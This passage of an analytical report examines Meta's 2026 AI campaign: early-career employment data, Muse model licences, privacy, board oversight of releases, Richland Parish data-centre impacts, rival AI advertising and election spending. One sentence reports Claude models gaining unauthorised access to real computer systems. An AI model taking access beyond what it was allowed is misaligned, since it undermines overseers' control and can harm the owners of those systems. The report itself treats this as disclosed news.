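The $30 limit also applies only to work that AI can do completely. Customers may want a human to teach their children or play at their wedding, and pay well for it even if a machine could do the job for much less. It is uncertain how many people could make a living from such work. If millions of people lost office jobs and retrained for it, its pay would fall too.

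Finally, people could receive income from sources other than their work, by owning shares in the companies that profit from AI or through tax-funded public payments. Zuckerberg promises people free tools, but a free tool provides an income only if somebody will pay for what its user makes. Public payments would be hard to reconcile with his July 2025 letter, in which he criticised rivals for wanting humanity to live on a "dole".

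### What employment data show so far

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP's records of millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to compare employment through June 2026 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. An occupation is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks or people already use AI for them. The paper found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

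The gap has grown from 16% in an earlier version of the study, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published in November 2025. They found it mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it. The gap remained when they excluded technology companies and when they controlled for problems affecting a whole firm. Employers had adjusted mostly by employing fewer young people and had not cut their pay much.

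Young people moving between occupations can widen the gap, so a 19% gap does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. For example, 100 young people might work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten of the first group become nurses and electricians because nobody will hire them as programmers, the groups become 90 and 110. Employment in exposed occupations is then 18% lower than in the others, but all 200 people still have jobs. This helps explain how the economists could find a large gap and no general loss of employment. The ten may still be worse off if they trained for years to be programmers.

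Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the AI explanation "flawed" and think other causes are more plausible. One possible cause is the rise in American interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More expensive borrowing can lead firms to stop hiring beginners, and it may have affected software and other office work more than nursing. Adjusting for a firm's overall troubles does not fully separate the effect of interest rates from that of AI, because a firm short of money may cut junior office jobs first. However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

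Brynjolfsson and colleagues count how many people are employed, while the research that SIEPR cites measures hiring, which reacts much faster. If a company with 1,000 employees normally replaces the 100 who leave each year, cutting its hiring by 20% for a year reduces its headcount by only 2%, to 980. Young people notice the drop in hiring first because they are looking for their first jobs.

Researchers also define exposure in different ways. According to Brookings, an American think tank, they usually combine a measure of exposure or use with employment records for each occupation. If one team counts what AI could do and another counts what people ask it to do, they may put the same occupation in different groups. None of these methods would reliably catch layoffs like Meta's, which the company said were partly to pay for AI, because somebody can lose a job for that reason even if AI can't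 do any of the work.

The studies all record how employers responded to the AI they had, so none of them can show what more capable systems will do. Meta's experience suggests how quickly those responses could change. In the first half of 2026, its agents weren't good enough to replace 60% of a team. A study of Meta's workforce in those months would have found that most jobs were safe, but it could not have shown whether they would still be safe after another year of progress.

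Wages may also change little before AI starts to replace workers. Suppose a worker earns $25 an hour, and improvements in AI cut the cost of automating the work from $300 an hour to $30. The worker keeps the job at the same pay, so the statistics show no effect. If the cost then falls tenfold again, to $3, the employer can replace the worker for about an eighth of the wage. Only this second improvement would appear in the data, even though the first was also tenfold.

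### What Altman and Amodei predicted

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both softened their forecasts about jobs before Meta's film appeared. In June 2025, Altman compared AI to an intern who could work for a couple of hours, and said it would eventually resemble an experienced software engineer who could work for a couple of days. He later admitted that he had been wrong about entry-level office jobs. This fits the payroll data reasonably well, since young people's employment has suffered in exposed occupations but has not collapsed. But he was admitting a mistake about timing, which does not settle what will happen when AI resembles the experienced engineer.

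Press reports often exaggerate Amodei's original forecast. Osmonbekov, for example, wrote that Amodei once claimed AI could eliminate 50% of white-collar jobs. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. If a fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level, leaving out "entry-level" turns a forecast about a tenth of white-collar jobs into one about half of them. The five-year period also runs until 2030, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

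Osmonbekov noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives changed their tone. Investors may like to hear that AI will replace expensive workers, but voters and regulators do not, so it is hard to tell how the planned sales would affect what the executives say.

Amodei now expects that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining part will expand, making people about ten times as productive. Even if he is right, many people could still lose their jobs. If ten architects can each design ten times as many houses, all ten will stay busy only if customers want ten times as many designs. If customers want three times as many, three architects will be enough. Those three might earn more, because the last tenth of the work would still require them. Once AI could do that part too, their wages would have to compete with the price of compute.

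## What Meta promised alongside the campaign and what it has delivered

Predictions about employment will take years to test, but Zuckerberg also made promises in the essay that can be checked sooner, about open models, a private agent, the board's power over releases, and benefits for towns that host Meta's data centres. By early December 2026, Meta had made the most progress on the open models, though it released the larger one later than it had suggested and with more restrictions than the word "open" implies.

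### Open models

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon". *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)* (Illingworth, 2026) pointed out that "resume" implies Meta had stopped. Meta had paused its largest Llama 4 model in 2025 and had not released an open-weight model of that class since.

Meta's announcements on the day of the essay were more specific. It released a small model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would open the weights of a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the "coming weeks", Axios reported. That version, Muse Spark Open, came out on 15 October, just over nine weeks later.

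| | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Parameters | 30 billion | 816 billion, of which 42 billion work on any one token |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Hardware at home | A laptop or one consumer graphics card | Two Mac Studio computers with the most memory available |

Glimmer is the more open of the two. Its standard Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the licence "clean" and a step up from the "janky" licences of Meta's Llama models. Meta made Glimmer by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Hugging Face (2026) recommended it for private work such as analysing documents on one's own computer. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, the model takes up about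 15 gigabytes, so it can fit on the laptop mentioned in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

Glimmer is competitive for its size but does not lead. Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, reported that it mostly beat Qwen3.6, a slightly smaller Chinese model, in Meta's own tests but scored slightly lower on an independent index. Glimmer also needs unusually little memory to keep track of a long conversation. Raschka puts the figure at 52 kibibytes per token (a word or part of one), compared with 840 for Google's similarly sized Gemma 4.

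Few people could run Muse Spark Open at home. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold the whole model. At two bytes per parameter, its 816 billion parameters would take 1,632 gigabytes, so the model fits only if it is compressed to about one byte per parameter. The computers read only the 42 billion parameters needed for each token. At Meta's figure of 1.2 terabytes a second, reading those 42 gigabytes takes 0.035 seconds, which allows at most about 29 tokens a second if the machines take turns. Reading all 816 gigabytes for each token would allow fewer than two tokens a second.

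This is impressive engineering, but an earlier Mac Studio with as much memory cost about $9,500 in 2025, so a pair at that price would cost about $19,000. Most users will access the model through a company that hosts it. They still benefit from the open weights, because several hosts can compete on price.

The licence restricts that competition somewhat. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free. But a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and Meta forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. Muse Spark Open is therefore not open source under the usual definition, which doesn't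 allow a licence to exclude a field of use.

The ban on using the model in critical infrastructure fits badly with Zuckerberg's essay, in which he argues that widely available AI will help people secure important systems. A water company might be the sort of defender he has in mind, yet it could not build the model into its control systems. Meta may have good reason to keep an AI model away from a water plant's pumps, but the ban is still the kind of central restriction that Zuckerberg urges other labs to be extremely careful about.

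The licence may also affect how European regulators treat the model. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, linked the release to the European Union's AI Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. Meta would have trouble claiming this exemption because the licence restricts both commerce and use.

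Meta's own test results, as reported by Riley, support its description of Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model. On JobBench, a test of agents, it scored 61.8, about twice the 31.1 of Inkling, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Chinese models did better at coding. Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 76.4 for Muse Spark Open. On MCP-Atlas, in which a model must choose which of 220 software tools to use, Muse Spark Open beat every rival that Meta listed.

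Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta said the model would stay proprietary and that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. This breaks no promise, since Zuckerberg had promised only "some" open models. It is harder to reconcile with his warning in the essay that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He could reply that Meta is not keeping Muse Wonder for itself because people can use it through Meta's products, but OpenAI and Anthropic could say the same about most of their models.

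### The Muse agent and the promise of privacy

Zuckerberg's most ambitious product promise was that everyone would have an exceptionally capable personal agent working around the clock on their health, finances, career and relationships. Meta launched its free Muse agent four weeks after the essay. According to Kanchwala's *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, Zuckerberg has said that Meta delayed the launch for additional safety checks and that it works with outside evaluators. He was evidently willing to delay his own product, even though he wrote that delaying American models by even a month could be dangerous.

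Zuckerberg also promised a fully private mode in which "even Meta cannot see or grant access to your information", and compared it with encryption on WhatsApp. It is unclear whether Muse has such a mode. Axios noted in August that Meta's policies let it train on almost everything people typed into Meta AI, its older chatbot, though Meta had recently added an incognito mode. An incognito mode would meet Zuckerberg's promise only if Meta could not read the conversations at all, but the term can also mean that a conversation disappears from the user's history or that the company does not train on it.

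WhatsApp can make this promise about messages because its servers can deliver them without reading them. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message, and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. Meta's servers can still record who wrote to whom and when, and encryption does not stop the recipient from showing the message to somebody else.

An agent that runs on Meta's servers has to read a request to act on it, so encrypting the request on its way from the phone keeps out eavesdroppers but not Meta. Illingworth points out that this already happens in WhatsApp, where a message to Meta AI loses its end-to-end encryption so that the model can read it.

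Engineers can narrow the gap with confidential computing. A special chip seals off an area of memory that the rest of the server cannot read, then signs a statement identifying the software running inside. The user's phone checks the statement and sends its data only if outside researchers have been able to inspect that version of the software. The software in the sealed area decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the answer and sends it back. Meta announced such a system for WhatsApp's AI features in 2025, so a private mode is technically plausible. Users would have to trust the chip's maker, and an independent party would have to inspect the software every time Meta changed it.

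Keeping an agent's work private is harder than protecting a single question to a chatbot. If the agent works overnight while the phone is off, the keys to its owner's email and bank account must be available somewhere other than the phone. It also needs to remember things for months, and the company has to protect those memories as carefully as the conversation. Finally, it has to share information with outsiders. Zuckerberg writes that his own agent orders ingredients for baking with his daughter. Even a perfect private mode could only hide the conversation from Meta, because the shop would still need to know what to deliver and where.

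People who want privacy now can run Glimmer on their own computers, where their questions can stay on the machine and they don't have to rely on Meta's promises about what happens on its servers. But Glimmer is much less capable than Meta's largest models, and it would have to contact other services to search the web or book a table.

Meta's past gives people some reason to want that independence. Illingworth recalls that in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for deceiving users about who could get their personal information. Researchers also found that Meta's tracking code on ordinary websites had been connecting to the Facebook and Instagram apps on Android phones, which let Meta link people's browsing to their accounts even in incognito mode. Meta stopped this on 3 June 2025, the day the researchers published their findings.

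Zuckerberg also promised that AI will give each person a tutor "with a PhD in every subject and unlimited patience". Illingworth describes an earlier attempt, a personalised learning platform called Summit Learning. Zuckerberg and his wife's charitable organisation had put $99 million into it by April 2019. By the 2018–19 school year, a quarter of the schools that had started using the platform had dropped it, and it closed in 2023 after struggling to show the promised gains.

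AI tutors may do better, but their design matters a lot. In an experiment led by Hamsa Bastani with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, an ordinary chatbot raised marks in mathematics practice by 48%, and one that gave hints written by teachers raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had never had one. In a Harvard study, physics students learned about twice as much with a carefully designed AI tutor as in an active-learning class, and in less time. Illingworth complains that Zuckerberg does not say which kind of tutor Meta is building.

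### How advertising affects a free agent

A free agent costs money to run, and Meta has already found a way to earn some of that money from users' conversations with its AI. In October 2025, the company told users that it would soon use these interactions to personalise the content and advertisements they saw. Illingworth reports that the change took effect that December in most regions, but not in the United Kingdom, the European Union or South Korea. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails might then see advertisements for boots on Instagram.

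This is less troubling than an agent recommending a particular pair of boots because the manufacturer paid. The hiker still gets honest advice about trails and can ignore the advertisement. Austin warned that an agent funded by advertising could make paid recommendations, but there is no evidence that Muse does. Even the milder practice gives Meta a reason to keep people talking about things they might buy.

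A fully private mode would be expensive for Meta. Its advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was roughly $16.50 per daily user, although advertisers value American users far more than the average user. If people moved their plans, purchases and questions into conversations that Meta could not read, the company would pay for the computing and learn nothing it could use to sell advertisements. Meta might accept the loss to win users, offer the private mode only to people who pay, or make it hard to find.

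Meta more openly offers a discount in exchange for privacy in its service for software developers. According to Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, Meta offers a version of Muse Spark 1.2 called Contributor at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. It has the same weights as the standard version but is substantially cheaper because Meta may train on its inputs and outputs. This is a fair trade for a developer testing code. It is less clearly fair for the customers of an app built on Contributor, because Meta may train on their conversations while the developer gets the discount.

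Zuckerberg proposed an auction of extra computing power for personal agents that would "guarantee that everyone gets the lowest price possible", but he does not say how it would work. In one common design, all the winners pay the highest losing bid. If Meta had room for three jobs and four people bid $5, $4, $3 and $2, the top three would each pay $2. The guarantee would be true in a narrow sense, because at any lower price more people would want a place than Meta had room for. But if three new people bid $20 at a busy hour, the price would rise to $5 and everyone who had paid $2 would be outbid.

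Users' and advertisers' interests would conflict most when a user wanted to buy less. Meta now defines alignment as helping people achieve "their goals, not ours". Someone who asked a loyal agent to cut their spending would expect it to cancel subscriptions, wait for sales and block tempting ads, including those on Instagram. Meta could show that it takes its definition seriously by letting Muse do these things and by publishing a rule that nobody can pay to change Muse's recommendations.

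### The board's power over releases

Zuckerberg wrote that it would not be in his own interest, Meta's or the world's for him alone to decide how to deploy superintelligence. Meta was therefore giving its independent directors "the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models". They would also review whether each release met those criteria. He encouraged other labs to do something similar, because their chief executives also have extensive authority over releases.

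This would be a change from Meta's rules in the spring. On 8 April, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a new safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Under the framework, staff first test a model without its safeguards, and the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk decide how dangerous it is. Staff then add safeguards and assess the remaining danger. Either of the two officials can ask for more tests or safeguards, or approve the model for release. Meta's board of directors had only a general duty to oversee the company's compliance with its rules.

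Under the August promise, directors "review" whether a release meets the criteria. The wording leaves open whether they could stop a release or might only receive a report a month after millions of people have downloaded the model. For open weights, such a report would come too late to prevent harm.

The release of Muse Spark Open was an early chance for Meta to show its new structure at work. Meta said in its October announcement that the model had additional safety training and had met the thresholds for release in a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It did not say whether the directors had approved those thresholds or reviewed the release. It published a model card with detailed results the same day but said the full evaluation report would be "available soon", so people could download the model before they could read the report. In the April framework, Meta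 had promised a report on each release "in a timely manner", which leaves room for a delay.

Even a board with a clear power of veto would answer to Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. This has given him about 60% of the votes with roughly a seventh of the shares. He can therefore decide who sits on the board, and he might remove a director who blocked an important release.

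The board could still be of some use. Removing a director for raising a safety concern would attract attention, and directors can ask for documents that outsiders never see. If the board refused in writing to approve a model, and Meta released it anyway and it caused harm, the refusal could be used against Meta in court. But these checks work mainly through publicity or lawsuits, so they depend on outsiders learning what the directors decided. Meta could help by publishing the criteria, the date the board approved them, and a short statement of the board's findings on each model.

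Outside auditors could provide some of the independence that the board lacks. Meta, Google, OpenAI and others have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, agreeing to internal and external audits and to scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Unless it does, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can leave the accord.

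### Richland Parish

Zuckerberg's evidence that AI benefits local communities comes from Richland Parish, a rural district in north-eastern Louisiana where Meta is building one of its largest data centres. He writes that teachers there received a $50,000 bonus this year because Meta's investment had increased tax revenue. The superintendent told Meta that teachers were moving to the parish from across the country.

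The bonus has given the teachers who receive it a more tangible benefit from AI than anything in the film. It is close to the average annual salary of a teacher in Louisiana, and paying it to 100 teachers costs $5 million, which a poor rural district could hardly raise without a new tax.

The $50,000 bonus for teachers may not last, however. Construction can bring in a lot of sales tax as builders buy materials and workers spend their wages, but most of that revenue stops when the work is finished. Property tax lasts longer, though governments often reduce it to attract a large investor. Zuckerberg does not say which taxes paid for the bonuses or how much the parish expects to collect in later years.

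When Meta announced the project in 2024, it expected about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs, about a tenth as many. Even so, 500 jobs matter in a small parish.

Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with speculators who build without investing much in the community. Meta has made a large commitment to the site, but under a deal announced in October 2025, funds managed by the investment company Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the project and Meta leases the buildings. The first leases run for four years, with options to extend. Meta also guaranteed investors part of the site's value if it leaves within a certain period, so leaving early would be expensive.

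He says that Meta keeps electricity prices low by building its own power generation wherever it invests. In Louisiana, the regional utility, Entergy, is building it. In August 2025, the state's Public Service Commission allowed Entergy to build three gas-fired power stations, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, mainly to supply the data centre. Meta agreed to pay for power under a 15-year contract. Consumer advocates objected that the plants could run for 30 years or more, and that other customers might have to pay the remaining costs if Meta did not renew.

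If customers repaid a $3 billion investment in equal parts over 30 years, for example, $1.5 billion would remain unpaid when the contract ended. If Meta stayed or another large customer replaced it, households might pay nothing extra and could even benefit from newer plants. Otherwise, they would be paying for power stations built for Meta.

Burning the gas also harms the environment. Austin notes that Meta left RE100, a group of companies that have committed to using only renewable electricity, a few weeks before the essay because it was using so much gas for its data centres. He hoped that teachers in Richland Parish would not have to spend their bonuses on treatment for illnesses made worse by pollution. The gas plants were still under construction, so nobody could yet have measured their effects on health.

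Residents near the site have also complained about heavy construction traffic and crashes on farm roads that used to be quiet. A bonus for local teachers does not compensate the people who live beside the lorry routes.

Meta has promised that by 2030 it will restore more water than it uses in the watersheds where it operates, and twice as much as it uses where water is scarce. If a data centre in a dry area used 100 million litres, Meta would have to restore 200 million, perhaps by repairing a wetland or making farm irrigation less wasteful. Such projects can help a whole river basin without helping a particular household. A wetland that filled in March would do little for a farm 50 kilometres away if a data centre drew down the farm's groundwater in August. Annual figures for each site would let residents follow Meta's progress before 2030.

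### The fund, the academy and earlier advertising

Zuckerberg introduced the Future Is For Everyone Fund in a single sentence of the essay. Fox Business reported that the fund would start with $1 billion and that Richland Parish had partly inspired it. Axios listed teachers, first responders, and energy and water infrastructure among the intended beneficiaries. Meta said it would work out the details with each community.

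A billion dollars shared equally among 25 small towns would give each $40 million, enough for a new school or a water-treatment plant. The effect depends on how quickly Meta pays. Over ten years, each town would receive $4 million a year. For Meta, a billion dollars is a modest sum, about 0.7% of the roughly $140 billion it expects to invest in 2026.

PPC Land noted that the essay doesn't give the fund's amount, start date or eligibility rules, or say how it will be governed. Meta's announcement gave the amount, but the other details matter more to a town negotiating over a data centre. The fund is for American communities where Meta "owns and operates" data centres, and it is unclear how that applies to a site like Richland Parish, where outside investors own most of the project. A town also needs to know whether the money would add to its tax revenue or make up for a tax break, and whether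 it could lose the money by opposing an expansion.

The training programme is further along. America's Workforce Academy offers free training in skilled trades and a guaranteed job in the areas where Meta is building. Axios reported that its first class graduated the week before Zuckerberg's essay. The value of the guarantee depends on pay and on how long the jobs last. The training is useful even if the job is temporary, because an electrician can take the skill to another employer when a building is finished.

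Meta advertised the benefits of its data centres before it made any of these promises. Late in 2025, it ran television commercials in which residents of Altoona, Iowa, said a Meta data centre had brought jobs to their farming town and a future for its young people. The New York Times reported that Meta had spent more than $6 million on the campaign in two months. Meta showed the commercials well beyond Iowa, including in Washington, where the audience included people who write the rules for building data centres.

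## How other companies and campaign groups have advertised about AI

On 9 July 2026, two weeks before Meta released its film, Anthropic published "There's hope in hard questions", a film advertising its chatbot Claude that dwells on the fears Meta's narrator dismisses. OpenAI and Microsoft have mostly advertised what people can do with their products. Investors, executives and campaigners also paid for election advertisements in 2026 to try to shape AI law, though few of these mentioned AI.

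### Anthropic's "There's hope in hard questions"

The London agency Mother made the 90-second film, and the picture-research firm STALKR found many of its photographs. According to STALKR's page *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), the film aired extensively during the football World Cup. Landymore (2026) reports in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* that it was shown during the quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. It is therefore almost certainly what Osmonbekov called "Claude's World Cup ad" when she contrasted it with Meta's in Fortune, although she did not give its title.

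The film opens with a burning house. Members of the public ask questions over a montage of still photographs, and much of the menace comes from the pictures. When someone asks whether people can trust AI, the film shows software scanning the faces in a crowd. When another person asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", it shows a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The longest published extract from the script, in Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions*, also includes questions about whether AI will benefit most people and what work would mean if AI took almost all the jobs.

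About halfway through, the questions become hopeful. The speakers wonder whether AI could help them make connections in their community, become better teachers and mothers, or cure diseases. The last question in the extract is "What if we started to be more human again?"

In its announcement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic named more fears, including the devaluing of creative work, people losing the ability to think for themselves, and powerful AI in the wrong hands. It said it had asked 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and concerns. Visitors to the campaign's website can listen to some of the people Anthropic met. One is Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for a chronic illness to be diagnosed and asks whether AI could speed up diagnosis.

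Reactions to Anthropic's film were sharply divided. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI competes with Anthropic, wrote "i thought this was satire". Landymore quotes a popular post that mocked Anthropic for showing gravestones "for half a second" to raise the question of stopping a dangerous superintelligence. TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* quotes YouTube comments ranging from "dystopian marketing slop" to "the greatest commercial I've ever seen". STALKR, which worked on the film, reported that the trade magazine AdAge ranked the film first among five creative campaigns.

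The marketing commentator Calkins (2026), in *Brands in the News*, called Anthropic's ad a "huge miss". He liked the striking visuals but thought the questions had too little to do with Claude. Engadget made a similar complaint about Meta's film. Both companies used most of their expensive airtime to set a mood.

### How it compares with Meta's film

| | Anthropic's film | Meta's film |
|---|---|---|
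| Fears | Untrustworthy AI, nobody able to stop it, mass unemployment, benefits for only a few | Less connection and being left behind |
| Response to them | Hopeful questions | A denial and an appeal to Meta's past |
| AI in use | Facial recognition in a crowd, but reviewers mention nobody using Claude | Two glimpses of Meta's AI on screens |
| Evidence | None in the film, and surveys of public opinion on the website | The company's age and number of users |
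| Opponent | Nobody | "Some people" |

Anthropic treats the fears with more respect. Its film states the worry about unemployment in full, whereas Meta's narrator mentions the fear of being left behind only to reject it. But Anthropic doesn't answer the worry either. The hopeful half of its film also consists of questions, which make no claim that viewers could ask Anthropic to prove. For example, a mother asks whether Claude could make people better parents, but nobody says that it would.

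The surveys don't fill this gap, because they record people's hopes and fears but cannot show whether the fears are justified. Anthropic's promise to track and report what it does about the questions, including where it falls short, is more useful. People can check whether Anthropic keeps it, which they cannot do with Meta's statement about its intentions. An early example of this reporting came on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents also showed that a company that worries about losing control of its models can still lose control of them.

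The question about the brakes is awkward for Anthropic. The company had said in a June blog post that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the development of the most advanced AI, but it has kept releasing stronger models. The film's published lines do not mention the position in the blog post. Fast Company Middle East wrote that hearing such questions from a company moving at "breakneck speed" felt "a bit rich for many".

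Unlike this film, Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in February attacked a rival. They showed a chatbot interrupting a personal conversation to sell something, and then the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI had just announced that it would put advertising into ChatGPT. The marketing professor Scott Galloway told Fortune (2026) that someone who tells a chatbot about their depression and is immediately offered a drug will stop trusting it. The campaign won the Film Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival. Its criticism applies at least as well to Meta, given how the company uses conversations with its AI.

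### What a careful company gains from warnings

Warnings about AI can help Anthropic sell its models. A business choosing between two AI systems will care more about which is safer after hearing how badly they can go wrong. Gioino (2026) writes in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that the company's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. An Instagram user quoted by Fast Company Middle East called the gloom in the film's first half "Claude's business model".

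This gives people a reason to examine Anthropic's warnings, but it doesn't make them false. A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke-alarm makers do. How a company acts when caution could lose it money is better evidence of what it believes. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, which can lose a company a lot of business. Even then its motives are hard to separate, because suing the government over the label also strengthened its image as the "good guy", according to Fast Company Middle East.

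Gioino thinks the film may have hurt Anthropic with everyone else. She compares it with airline advertising, citing the historian Richard Popp's finding that by the 1930s carriers avoided showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s with a campaign about its security, and in December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. According to an aviation security expert whom Gioino cites, the industry permanently stopped using the word "safe" because of the disaster.

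If she is right, Meta's cheerful montage is the more professional advertisement. But airlines could keep quiet about danger partly because governments licensed their pilots, inspected their aircraft and investigated their crashes, so passengers did not have to judge safety from a commercial. AI companies face much lighter rules, and if they also stopped talking about risk, the public would lose one of its main sources of information. Gioino also offers no evidence that Anthropic's film made anybody more afraid.

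Amodei rejected the idea that warnings had caused the public's dislike of AI. In an August post quoted by Willison (2026), he blamed decades of distrust in companies, governments and the technology industry. He doubted that a "glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would win trust back, and wrote that promises to cure cancer had become a cliché and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He did not name Meta, but the description fits its campaign well, which was then three weeks old. His standard applies equally to Anthropic, which had paid for its own glitzy, though less cheerful, campaign in July.

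### OpenAI's everyday scenes and Microsoft's office work

OpenAI ran its first television advertisement during the Super Bowl in February 2025. The film used moving dots to depict human advances, from fire and the wheel to the Moon landing, and ended with people using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks. In a discussion published by OpenAI (2025), David Droga, the founder of the agency that worked on the film, said he had wanted to link the company to "the arc of progress" and then make the ending more inviting. He acknowledged that excitement about AI came with "caution and nervousness", and hoped a restrained film would be calming among the noisier commercials.

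Kate Rouch, then OpenAI's chief marketing officer, had spent more than a decade at Meta, where she led marketing for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. She said the brief was simply to get people to notice the film and argue about the technology. She also said that almost 80% of ChatGPT's users were 35 or younger, which made her wary of addressing a faceless mass audience.

OpenAI turned to more everyday scenes in a set of films from September 2025. In one, a man cooks dinner for a date, and viewers then see that he had asked ChatGPT for a recipe that would show interest without seeming too keen. The scene is as warm as anything in Meta's film, but it also shows what the AI contributed, so viewers can decide whether they would want that sort of help.

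Microsoft's advertising has focused on productivity. In its 2024 Super Bowl commercial for Copilot, its AI assistant, people list things others have said they will never do, such as starting a business or earning a degree. They then ask Copilot to write code for a game, set a chemistry quiz or design a logo. Like Meta, Microsoft set its customers against unnamed doubters, but these people doubted the customers rather than AI. In AdNews, Mel Hay of The Digital Picnic described the company as "quietly playing the productivity card".

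Advertisements like these make smaller claims that are easier to test. Someone who sees Copilot write a chemistry quiz can try it that evening. But the advertisements leave out almost all of AI's wider effects, such as how it might change students' job prospects after they graduate.

### Election advertising in 2026

Several AI investors and executives paid for political advertising before the American midterm elections in November 2026 by giving to super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate their advertising with candidates. They date from a 2010 court case, SpeechNow, as LPE Project explains, and may take money from almost anyone except foreign nationals.

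Leading the Future, the largest industry-backed network, has separate super PACs to support Democrats and Republicans. *Leading the Future*, a page in Citation Needed's campaign-finance tracker, shows that four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million the network disclosed. They were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Brockman gave the money personally, though it is often described as OpenAI's.

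Public First, a rival network, wants stricter rules. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action. According to WYSU (2026), the non-profit opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". The table combines figures from Citation Needed and another tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which covers spending up to June.

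| Group | Known funding | Disclosed election spending | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | $80.8 million | $37.6 million over the whole campaign | A single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws |
| Public First's network | $20 million from Anthropic and $30 million from undisclosed donors | $18.9 million by June | Tighter regulation, with states free to act until Congress does |
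| Meta's committees | At least $65 million | $1.9 million by June | State politicians who are friendly to the industry |

These amounts are not directly comparable, because the last two rows leave out the summer and autumn. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a combined total of $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI super PACs. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of it, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

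The biggest contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had written a state bill to regulate AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that against him, so Public First must have spent about $13 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) put the support for Bores at $19 million, but the June tracker gives nearly the same figure, $18.9 million, as the total for both sides on the eve of the vote.

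Many of these advertisements did not tell New Yorkers that the argument was about AI. Leading the Future's affiliate attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the American immigration authorities. Bores said he had left over that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, had donated to Leading the Future. Public First's affiliate replied that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat.

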